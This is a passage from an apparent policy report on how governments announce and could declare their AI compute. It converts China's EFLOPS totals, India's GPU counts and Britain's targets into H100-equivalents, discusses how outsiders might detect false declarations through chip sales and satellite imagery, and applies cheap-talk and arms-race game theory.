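| Saudi Arabia | 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | May 2025 | Planned first delivery | HUMAIN, a state-owned company |
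| United Arab Emirates | Up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year | May 2025 | Preliminary agreement | A fifth for the Emirati company G42, the rest for American companies |
| United States | 110,000 Nvidia chips in Solstice and Equinox | October 2025 | Planned | The Energy Department and its industrial partners |
| United States | 44,544 AMD chips in El Capitan | November 2024 | Installed | The government |

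China's figure appears to cover the whole country. It comes from 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian report on a computing conference in Hunan. The article also reports that 52 Chinese centres have more than 10,000 AI chips each. The deputy head of a research centre made the 2030 forecast at the same conference, so it is weaker than a government target.

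The Indian and British figures cover only government programmes. The EU's gigafactories would be very large AI data centres. By October 2025, the EU had selected 19 smaller "AI factories", which offer companies access to public supercomputers. These vary greatly in size, so their number is a poor measure of compute.

Japan's entry is the easiest to use because it gives the chip model and the number of chips, which readers can convert into any other unit.

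### One number, several sizes

China's industry ministry put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The report gives neither the numerical precision of the calculations nor the chip models. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from Britain's science department, DSIT, also omits the precision, defining an exaFLOP only as a quintillion calculations a second.

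The table converts both countries' figures into H100-equivalents under three assumptions about what the authorities counted.

| If the figure means | China, 2,185 EFLOPS | UK in 2025, 21 EFLOPS | UK target, 420 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 2,210,000 | 21,200 | 425,000 |
| 8-bit operations | 1,100,000 | 10,600 | 212,000 |
| 8-bit operations with sparsity | 552,000 | 5,300 | 106,000 |

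The last row is almost certainly right for Britain. An anonymous website, *UK public-sector AI compute*, lists one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, at 21 AI-exaflops. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, so it could reach 21 AI-exaflops only at 8-bit precision with sparsity. The first row is more likely for China, because it comes closest to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. China has 104 times as much compute as the British programme if the figures are taken at face value, and more than 400 times as much on the likelier readings.

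The American example is more extreme. In October 2025 Nvidia said that Solstice and Equinox, two machines planned for the Energy Department's Argonne laboratory, would together deliver 2,200 EFLOPS. That works out to 20,000 trillion operations a second for each of their 110,000 chips, a speed the company advertises for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. At 16 bits without sparsity, the two machines would deliver about 250 EFLOPS. Comparing only the headline figures would wrongly suggest that one American laboratory was about to match all of China's compute.

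The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) announces 34,333 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) and lists rental prices for models from Nvidia's small L4 to its powerful B200, but it doesn't give the number of each model. The GPUs would equal about 4,200 H100s if all were L4s and about 78,000 if all were B200s, so the release alone leaves a range of almost nineteen to one. Neither extreme is realistic, since H100s reportedly made up most of the first batch.

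### Breaks in the Chinese series

A series of totals can show growth even if nobody knows the unit, as long as the unit stays the same, which China's probably did not. The National Data Administration reported 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024 and, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. China can hardly have multiplied its compute by almost 18 in a year. Officials more likely switched from counting 32-bit operations to counting 16-bit ones, which AI chips perform many times faster.

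There may be a smaller break in late 2025. The June 2026 figure was 177 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, and 24 Chasa gives growth of 146 per cent for September. It is possible to work backwards from these rates:

| End of | EFLOPS |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 789 (calculated) |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (calculated) |
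| December 2025 | 1,590 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 |

On these figures, capacity grew by 51 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and by only 37 per cent in the following six months. Companies may have rushed to install chips before the end of the year, or officials may have started counting more sites. The ministry announced in September 2026 that it now monitored computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Better monitoring can raise the reported total even if no new chips are installed.

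A private count gives a somewhat lower figure. The market research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur projected 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, up 87.9 per cent, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026). That implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, 14 per cent below the official total. Differences in what the two counts cover could easily explain a gap of this size.

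### How many of India's chips arrived?

India's programme began with a goal of 10,000 chips and has far exceeded it. Officials' later predictions were much less reliable.

| Date | What officials announced | What was in place |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2025 | 34,333 chips | About 14,000 accessible to users |
| June 2025 | About 50,000 within six months | Over 17,000 installed |
| December 2025 | – | Over 38,000 "onboarded" |
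| February 2026 | 20,000 more "in the coming weeks"; about 100,000 by the end of the year | 38,000 |
| June 2026 | – | Over 45,000 "onboarded" |

In May 2025, the figure of 34,333 counted chips that companies had offered to supply. Hindustan Times' *AI mission crosses 34K GPU capacity* reported that users had access to about 14,000 of them. A few days later, the programme's head, Abhishek Singh, said that around 18,000 were in place and that the rest would follow within two to three months (Abrar, 2025, *India doubles down on AI with Rs 10,000 crore fund*). Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reported that two of the ten companies from the first round of bidding had not yet installed any.

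The total was roughly 12,000 GPUs short of the 50,000 predicted for about December 2025. In February 2026 the minister promised 20,000 more within weeks, which would have brought the total to 58,000 (Digital India, 2026). A ministry statement in March still gave "more than 38 thousand", according to Digital India. By June the programme had added at least 7,000 of the promised 20,000, judging by the count in Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). An undated trade report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, puts the total at 62,000, which probably includes chips still on order.

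The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026) reported Singh's forecast of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. To meet it, the providers would have to install more GPUs in the second half of the year than they had since the programme began.

Some installed chips may also have been idle. *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges in building indigenous technology* (Aryan, 2025) reports that an official said in September 2025 that the main users occupied only 8,000 to 9,000 chips. The Financial Express cites a more recent report that nearly 80 per cent sit unused. The government told parliament that it had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by mid-2026 (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). The 45,000 chips could deliver that many hours in under nine days.

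According to Aryan, one developer alone, Sarvam, received about 4,100 chips for six months, or some 18 million chip-hours. The parliamentary total therefore probably leaves out the largest users, although no such exclusion appears in the reply as reported.

An Indian official asked in 2025 how many chips the country's programme had could have given the number on offer (34,333), installed (about 17,000) or in use (about 8,500), and a foreign government would want all three.

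### Is Britain on course for 420?

The British target covers the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for universities, companies and public bodies. In July 2025, DSIT promised to expand it twenty-fold by 2030, which means growing about 1.8-fold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so Britain could hit its target and still have a smaller share of the world's compute.

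The government took a small first step in January 2026, when it announced £36 million to make the Cambridge part of the resource six times as powerful by spring (DSIT, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). The anonymous website puts Dawn, Cambridge's existing machine, at about 1 AI-exaflop, so the upgrade would add about 5 and bring the total to 27, or 6 per cent of the target. The resource's capacity would then have to double every year to reach the target by 2030.

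It is unclear whether the upgrade arrived on time. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, notes that between November 2025 and November 2026, Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th in a world ranking of supercomputers and Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th. But the new Cambridge chips may form a separate machine, and the ranking does not measure AI performance directly.

A larger addition is due in 2030, at the very end of the period. DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, from June 2026, sets aside £750 million for a national AI supercomputer that is to start work that year. The release describes this money as new, so it seems to be separate from the "up to £750 million" that the roadmap had already promised for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. A foreign analyst adding up press releases could easily merge the two or count one of them twice.

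Announcements also tend to report openings but not closures. Britain's auditors found that Archer2, the national supercomputer, was due to close 13 months before its replacement could start, according to Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns*. Archer2 is used for general science, so this hardly affects the AI target, but a proper declaration would show such a gap in the year it happened.

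Even the 2030 target won't cover all of Britain's compute. Consultants for the government estimated that national programmes meet around 15 per cent of the country's demand for advanced compute. Their survey probably over-represented people who already use those programmes, so the true share may be lower. They also put current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, enough to keep about four million H100s running continuously. That is more than ChinaTalk estimates China has. Fifteen per cent of that demand would be about a hundred times what the AI Research Resource can supply. The two estimates can't both describe hours of computing that Britain actually uses, so a figure isn't fit for comparison just because a government published it.

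### The Gulf projects

The Saudi and Emirati announcements mix chips, gigawatts and dollars. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) describes an 18,000-chip delivery to HUMAIN as the core of a planned 500-megawatt cluster. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, the rule of thumb used earlier, those chips would need about 36 megawatts, or 7 per cent of the planned power. The newest chips draw more, but the first delivery would still use only a small part of the planned power. Someone who estimated the number of chips delivered from the 500-megawatt figure would overestimate it more than tenfold.

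In the Emirates, the first phase of the Stargate UAE campus was to have 1 gigawatt of capacity and about 100,000 chips, and to start operating in 2026. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no sign that the United States had approved the chip exports for either country's project. The following month, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. That was almost twice the first delivery for HUMAIN, but only about a third of the 100,000 a year for G42 in the preliminary agreement. Both companies would still have to buy and install the chips.

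Ownership of the chips bound for the UAE is clearer, at least on paper, than in most national announcements. American companies would own 400,000 of the 500,000 chips sent each year. If the UAE quoted the full figure as national compute, most of the chips it counted would belong to foreign companies.

### What announcements include and leave out

Governments write these statements for voters, investors and start-ups. DSIT illustrates its 420 AI ExaFLOPS with a billion people using calculators, who would have had to start calculating more than 8,000 years before Stonehenge. India's ministry lists hourly prices and the cheapest bidder for each chip. Both are of little use to a diplomat, although the price list shows which chip models are available.

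One advantage of public announcements over a return of holdings is that they include plans. A rival deciding how much to build may care more about China's capacity in 2030 than about its capacity last September. But plans are also the easiest thing for a government to exaggerate, for the reasons given earlier, and the Indian forecasts show how far even a successful programme can lag behind its officials' predictions.

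Published figures mostly leave out military compute. None of the Chinese, Indian or British announcements described here gives a figure for the armed forces or intelligence services. The United States is a partial exception, since El Capitan is used mainly for nuclear weapons work and its chip count is public. The US government has disclosed much less about the chips its intelligence agencies use.

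Published targets also omit *compute in other countries*. A total for facilities in China, for example, leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. India may have the opposite problem, because its national count would include chips that serve foreign customers. The winning GPU bidders there are likely to offer capacity to foreign firms, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

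Announcements do resemble formal declarations in one important way, because people can quote them back at the government. DSIT presented its target to Parliament, so members can ask each year how much of the 420 exists. The Financial Express compared India's claims with the budget and found that the government had cut the programme's 2025–26 allocation from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion. If a Chinese official told American negotiators that China had only half a million H100-equivalents, the negotiators could point to the figure of 2,185 EFLOPS and ask which precision he was using.

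### Are formal declarations redundant?

There is a reasonable case that published compute targets already serve as declarations. China's ministry published the country's June 2026 compute total on 20 July, a much shorter delay than in the UN arms register. It did so without a treaty because it wanted to advertise the country's progress. A government with its own reasons to publish may keep publishing when relations with its rivals are bad. Negotiations could make this less likely, because officials who now release a figure as industrial news might withhold it once it became a subject of diplomacy, much as China stopped reporting to the arms register over Taiwan.

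The case against treating published targets as declarations is that each government chooses the figure that suits it. Readers can correct for numerical precision if they know the number and model of the chips, as they do for Isambard-AI and the Argonne machines, but they know neither for China's national total. A planner in another country who assumed that the chips offered in India were already installed in May 2025 would have been wrong by a factor of about two. The United States has most of the world's compute but publishes no national total, so public announcements describe its compute less completely than any other country's.

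The second argument is stronger for comparing countries, while the first is stronger for following one country over time, provided its officials don't change the unit. Instead of completing a long new form, governments could attach a short standard note to the figures they already publish, listing the date, chip models, owners and exclusions. The note should also give separate figures for chips that are planned, ordered, installed and in use, since these can differ widely, as they do in India.

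India could complete most of a declaration from its contracts with providers. Britain has few public machines and could declare them quickly. China would find it harder because it uses American chips, which may be one reason its ministry prefers to report compute in EFLOPS.

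## Could outsiders detect a false declaration?

If a country declared one million AI chips but had well over 1.5 million, outsiders would probably notice. They would probably miss an omission of 100,000 chips unless the chips were in a large building that satellites could identify. Outsiders can estimate how many chips the manufacturers have sold and, independently, look for the data centres that house them. Sales estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI's public database of data centres covers less than half of the world's AI compute. Checks on China are weaker still, because Chinese companies make some of their own chips, buy others from smugglers and rent more abroad.

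### Counting chips from sales

Most chip makers don't publish exact sales numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts. According to its *Methodology* for chip sales, analysts take the revenue that Nvidia reports from AI computing each quarter, split it among chip models using what executives tell investors, and divide each share by an estimated price.

Suppose Nvidia earned $10 billion from H100s and the similar H200s in part of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that their average price that year was between $25,000 and $32,000, so Nvidia would have sold about 313,000 to 400,000 chips.

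Companies sometimes disclose a figure that tests these estimates. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped three million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, about 15 per cent too few. The error was much larger for Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million chips, about 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon then disclosed. Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

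Simple bookkeeping errors can also distort estimates. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the analysts found they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents to the world total.

Outsiders can compare sales estimates with the supply of parts, because AI chips need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which few companies make. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components, the share of memory in its "other" category rose to about 38 per cent in late 2024. That fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new US export controls. Unusual purchases of parts can therefore give some warning of chips that don't yet appear in sales figures.

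### What do the 20 million chips include?

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to work out how much of the world's stock outsiders could account for:

| | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
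| In data centres that Epoch AI had identified, whoever owned them | About 3 million | 15% |

Koopmanschap and Barten present these figures as numbers of chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI measures ownership in that unit, and ChinaTalk gives its world total as 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips happens to be similar, so the difference hardly affects the world total, but it matters more for a country with many slow chips.

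"Traced" means that analysts matched sales to a buyer, not that anyone found the chips. Epoch AI infers which buyers are Chinese partly from the chip model, because nearly all the chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls went to Chinese companies. It counts most chips when the supplier delivers them, sometimes to a server assembler, so they may not start running until months later. It doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

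The ownership data doesn't show where the chips are either. To check a declaration of the chips on a country's territory, analysts would have to combine sales data with customs records, as Epoch AI did for the national shares given earlier.

The total of 20 million also became outdated quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

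### Finding the buildings

The other route is to examine individual sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres explains that analysts first hear of a site from company announcements, the news, social media or other databases. They then use satellite images, permits and company documents to estimate its power, compute and cost.

By September 2026 the database covered an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI, up from the 15 per cent that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The November figure given earlier was about the same. But only three of the 86 sites were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, attributes this to what researchers can verify from open sources, not to where companies are building.

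Analysts have followed some Chinese sites closely, including Huawei's Horinger data centre. To work out when each building began operating, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses small clues in images, such as cars parked outside and coloured streaks over the cooling fans, which indicate that the fans are turning.

| Date of image | New building in operation | Estimated H100-equivalents at the site | Power of computing equipment |
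|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW |

If China had declared 41,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger in September 2026, foreign analysts would have had good grounds to question it. A declaration of 60,000 would have been harder to dispute, because satellite images don't show how full the racks are. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent. The site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents if every rack were full and 53,000 if half were.

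Nobody hid Horinger, either. Workers began clearing the land after an official ceremony, and the local government announced when a later building was complete.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis also sells companies its own model, which is based partly on satellite images. A government without satellites could probably buy a second estimate.

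### How small a site can satellites find?

The clearest sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. At 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, a data centre usually has a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computers need only about 2,000 square metres, so they can fit in a small building. A row of cooling towers on a building that size would look odd, since Koopmanschap and Barten found that only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

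At 1 megawatt, the equipment looks like what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof. At 0.1 megawatts, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

The researcher Joshua Clymer has tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed every site below. However, only four sites were below 10 megawatts, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Software that could find 40 per cent of such sites would still miss all four about 13 per cent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the smallest site the software can detect could be well below 10 megawatts.

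Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites were in the sample or how often the software mistook other buildings for data centres. False alarms would matter in a national search. If the software checked 100,000 buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 ordinary buildings.

*Power records* can help, because a data centre draws a large and steady load day and night. But so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. The records also show consumption rather than capacity, and AI data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. The main obstacle is access, since a government that had made a false declaration would be very unlikely to let foreigners see its power companies'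 records.

### Sites that a state hides on purpose

These limits apply to buildings nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

A site of that size could be important because, at the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run with ten times the compute of the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about a month.

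The 10,000 figure comes from Clymer's analysis alone, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that little research exists on concealment and that its possible range is very uncertain. They suggest a rough upper limit of about a million chips worldwide that could be in a hidden cluster, since many of the 4.5 million without a named owner can probably be traced. The real number could be higher, because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown building. This is true of most of the compute attributed to Chinese companies, since the public database has so few Chinese sites.

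Scher and Thiergart expect keeping track of chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. But their system starts with inspections or monitoring at the factory, which only a binding agreement would provide. Outsiders checking a voluntary declaration have to rely on sales estimates, which are much rougher.

### A declaration of one million chips

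Suppose Norland, a third invented country, declares one million H100s but has more. Suppose also that the outsiders' best estimate happens to equal its true stock. The declaration will stand out if it is below the bottom of their range. When the range extends 1.5 times in either direction, this means

true stock ÷ 1.5 > 1,000,000

so Norland would need to have left out more than 500,000 chips. The table gives the result for other kinds of evidence.

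| Evidence | Assumed error | Omission that would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of a well-documented chip | 15% either way | Over 176,000 |
| Sales, with Epoch AI's usual range | 1.5 times either way | Over 500,000 |
| Buildings, if outsiders find them all | 1.7 times either way | Over 700,000 |
| Buildings, if outsiders find 45% of the compute and measure it perfectly | The other 55% is missing | Over 1.2 million |
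| Norland's list of sites, compared with satellite images | One large site is missing from the list | About 10,000 |

The error of 1.7 times is the 90 per cent range that Epoch AI used for a single data centre in Mississippi. Applying it to a whole country is pessimistic, because overestimates at some sites would partly cancel underestimates at others. These errors would not cancel if the method for estimating computing power from cooling were wrong in the same direction everywhere.

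The last row shows why a list of sites is much easier to check than a national total. If Norland left 60,000 chips in one large, visible building off its list, a photograph could expose the omission, but the sales estimate would barely change. If Norland published only a total, outsiders could find the building and still not know whether Norland had counted it. Both methods could miss an omission of 300,000 chips in small or hidden sites.

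The outsiders' estimate could be too low. If it were only two-thirds of the true stock, and they allowed the usual range around it, Norland could have up to 2.25 million chips before its declared figure looked wrong.

Differences in dates can also cause false suspicion. If Norland's stock grew at the rate assumed earlier for Varland, an estimate made three months after the declaration would be about 26 per cent higher, even if both figures were correct. That difference alone is larger than the 15 per cent error in the first row of the table.

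*An inflated declaration* would be somewhat easier to detect. With the usual range, a claim of one million chips would look too high if Norland had fewer than 667,000, so outsiders could detect an exaggeration of about 333,000. Photographs would also show if a declared data centre had no roof or cooling, but not if its racks were empty.

### Chinese chips and rented chips

Dividing revenue by price works less well for Huawei, so Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 AI chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI thinks the low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

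Suppose 400,000 of Norland's million chips were domestic, but outsiders knew only that the domestic number was between 200,000 and 800,000. Even if they counted the other 600,000 chips perfectly, their estimate of the total would range from 800,000 to 1.4 million.

The estimates could be missing only a limited amount of Chinese production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and its supply of memory is a major constraint. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. An error in Huawei's figures could therefore change the estimate of China's total compute considerably, but would have little effect on the estimate for the world.

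Smuggling creates a larger uncertainty about the chips China already has. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024. It is also unclear whether Epoch AI's ownership data includes them. According to its main page, the Chinese figures exclude smuggled chips, but according to the changelog, analysts added them on 30 April 2026. The 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China probably exclude smuggled chips, because Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would otherwise be well over half of the total instead of roughly a third.

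Adding the full range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate gives China between 1.4 million and 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China's official figure for that date equals about 1.6 million if officials counted 16-bit operations. That is within the outside range, but a figure a million higher would be too, so outsiders could not tell from the total whether officials had included the smuggled chips.

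Offshore renting makes the outside estimates hard to compare. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute includes both smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. If China honestly declared the chips on its territory, a critic using ChinaTalk's figure could wrongly accuse it of hiding the rented ones. Outsiders would need the customer records of data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere to check a declaration of the compute Chinese companies use.

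### What intelligence agencies could add

Intelligence agencies can probably do better than public researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research can, but say public information gives little basis for estimating what agencies could achieve by combining all their methods.

Some of the agencies' tools are better at confirming a suspicion than at searching a country. Sensors can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from a data centre, even an underground one, but someone has to place them near the suspected site. Intercepted communications may reveal little about a training run, because most of its traffic stays inside the building. Satellites can't count the chips inside a building the way they could count Soviet tanks.

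People may be a better source, since building a large data centre takes construction crews, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. This source also becomes weaker for smaller sites, which employ fewer people.

The US government can also require American companies to hand over sales records. Officials with Nvidia's invoices would not need to guess prices, so their error for American chips might be much smaller than Epoch AI's. The invoices would help less with chips that middlemen had resold, and not at all with Huawei's.

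An intelligence agency that found a data centre missing from a declaration might say nothing in public, because the evidence could expose an informant or show how good its satellites were. A government considering a false declaration would then have little idea how likely it was to be found out. If past omissions drew no public response, a rival might have noticed them and preferred to keep watching.

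## Can a declaration that nobody can verify still reassure?

An unverified declaration can reassure a rival a little if a state with chips to hide would be less likely to make the same statement. Much of its value comes later, when other evidence supports or contradicts it. North Korea's 1992 plutonium declaration and South Africa's 1991 uranium inventory were both useful in this way. However, international inspectors checked both of them, and a voluntary declaration of compute has no inspectors. A false or partial declaration can also do harm by raising suspicion or falsely reassuring a rival.

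### When every state would say the same thing

Sceptics argue that a peaceful government may want its rivals to believe that it has few chips, and so may a government that plans to surprise them. If both would declare the same low figure, the rivals learn nothing from it.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much depends on this. Suppose Corvia thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Varland, the other invented country, hides nothing. Varland then declares a low figure, as it certainly would if it were honest. The chance that it hides nothing is now

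0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × *q*)

where *q* is the share of hiders that would declare the same low figure. If every hider would do so, *q* is 1 and the answer is still 50 per cent. If only 40 per cent would, the answer rises to 71 per cent.

The other 60 per cent of hiders would have to stay silent or admit to more chips. Some might do so because they feared exposure, as in the condition for lying given earlier, and others because they wanted to impress investors. But Corvia can't observe *q*. If it assumes 40 per cent when every hider would lie, its confidence will be 21 percentage points too high.

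The same calculation shows that declarations can't always reassure, because a low declaration is reassuring only if its absence would be alarming. Before Varland declares anything, Corvia puts the probability of a low declaration at 70 per cent. In the other 30 per cent of cases, Corvia would conclude that Varland was a hider.

### How much can cheap talk convey?

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. They found that when the two want different things, the sender reveals only a range that contains the number. The more similar their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

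Suppose Varland could have any number of chips up to one million, all equally likely, and Corvia builds as many as it thinks Varland has. Varland wants Corvia to build 100,000 fewer than Varland actually has, and dislikes large misses much more than small ones. Varland can then credibly say whether it has more or fewer than 700,000 chips, but nothing more precise. If it says "fewer", Corvia builds 350,000, the middle of the range, and if it says "more", Corvia builds 850,000. If Varland has exactly 700,000 chips, it wants Corvia to build 600,000, and either answer leaves Corvia 250,000 away from that. If Varland has any other number, the true answer brings Corvia closer to what Varland wants than the false one would, so Varland has no reason to lie.

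Varland could credibly distinguish up to five ranges if it wanted Corvia to build only 20,000 fewer, but it could convey nothing if it wanted at least 250,000 fewer. An exact figure such as 412,318 would therefore deserve no more trust than a rough one.

The example favours declarations because it assumes that Varland doesn't want Corvia to build too little. Many rivals would be happy for the other side to build nothing. Such a state would say "fewer" whatever it had, so the sceptic would be right.

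An alarming statement may be easier to believe than a reassuring one. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) argues that talk alone can change how adversaries see each other's intentions. In its model, a threatened state can stand firm or back down, but it also has other options, such as building arms or finding new allies. A hostile statement can provoke these responses, so a state has some reason not to make one lightly. By this reasoning, Corvia should take a high declaration from Varland more seriously than a low one, unless Varland has an obvious motive to boast.

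### Can talk prevent an arms race?

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) makes the best theoretical case that unverified statements can reassure. In its model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Most governments would prefer that neither side built, but would build if they expected the other to. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's.

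The table gives the payoffs with invented numbers. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90.

| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 − cost | 9 − cost |
| Don't build | −100 | 0 |

The 10 per cent of governments whose cost of building is below 9 build whatever their rival does. The other 90 per cent would rather not build. But for a government with a cost of 15, the 10 per cent chance of being unarmed against an armed rival gives not building an expected payoff of −10, compared with −6.9 for building, so it builds too. Governments that reason this way raise the share of builders to 20 per cent, which frightens more governments into building. The share then rises to 30, 41 and 51 per cent, and eventually every government builds.

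In general, the fear spreads to everyone if *F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*. Here *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less, and *d* is the loss from being the only unarmed side. If low-cost governments are rare enough, the condition fails and the fear can die out.

Suppose each government can first call itself a "dove" or a "hawk". One would expect them all to say "dove", since every government wants its rival unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström show that they may not:

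- *Normal* governments, with high costs, say "dove" to avoid a race.
- *Very tough* governments, which include those that always build, also say "dove", because they hope to face an unarmed rival.
- *Fairly tough* governments, in between, say "hawk". They mostly want to do whatever the other side does, and this message removes the doubt.

If two governments both declare themselves hawks, neither builds, but if one declares itself a hawk and the other a dove, both build. When two doves meet, the normal ones don't build and the very tough ones do. Because the fairly tough governments have identified themselves as hawks, a dove that meets another dove is less likely to be facing a builder, and mutual fear no longer drives normal governments to build against each other. If governments that always build are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. The drawback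 is that a normal government sometimes trusts a very tough one, which then builds.

How far this applies to AI depends on how much a government would gain by building alone. Talk helps in the model because that gain is small for most governments. It doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side prefers to build regardless of what the other does. An American official who thinks the United States must keep its lead in any case, as Bessent has said of American laboratories, is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. The messages in the model are also about intentions, whereas a chip count is about capability. The closest equivalent to calling oneself a dove would be a statement of plans. Even when talk could help, both sides may ignore it, which is also a possible outcome in the model.

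### Why silence looks bad

Silence can be revealing when honest claims can be proved. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this idea around 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman may conceal facts about a product or describe them vaguely, but can't misreport them. If disclosure is free and the buyer notices any omission, the buyer assumes the worst about what is missing, so the salesman's best choice is to disclose everything.

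Suppose five states have 100,000, 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 chips, and each wants to look as small as possible. If all are silent, outsiders assume each has the average, 300,000. The smallest state therefore gains by proving its true figure. The average for the rest is then 350,000, so the state with 200,000 does the same, followed by those with 300,000 and 400,000. The largest state gains nothing by disclosing, but outsiders can infer its figure because it is the only one still silent. Economists call this unravelling.

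Several of the assumptions fail for compute:

| Unravelling requires | AI compute |
|---|---|
| A state can prove its figure | It can show visitors 200,000 chips, but can't easily prove that it has no others |
| Disclosure costs little | A list of sites may help an attacker, and an honest total may lead to tighter export controls |
| Everyone knows that the state has the figure | Many governments have never counted |
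| All states want to look the same way | Some want to look weak, others strong, and many want both |
| Readers interpret silence correctly | They may not, even in simple cases |

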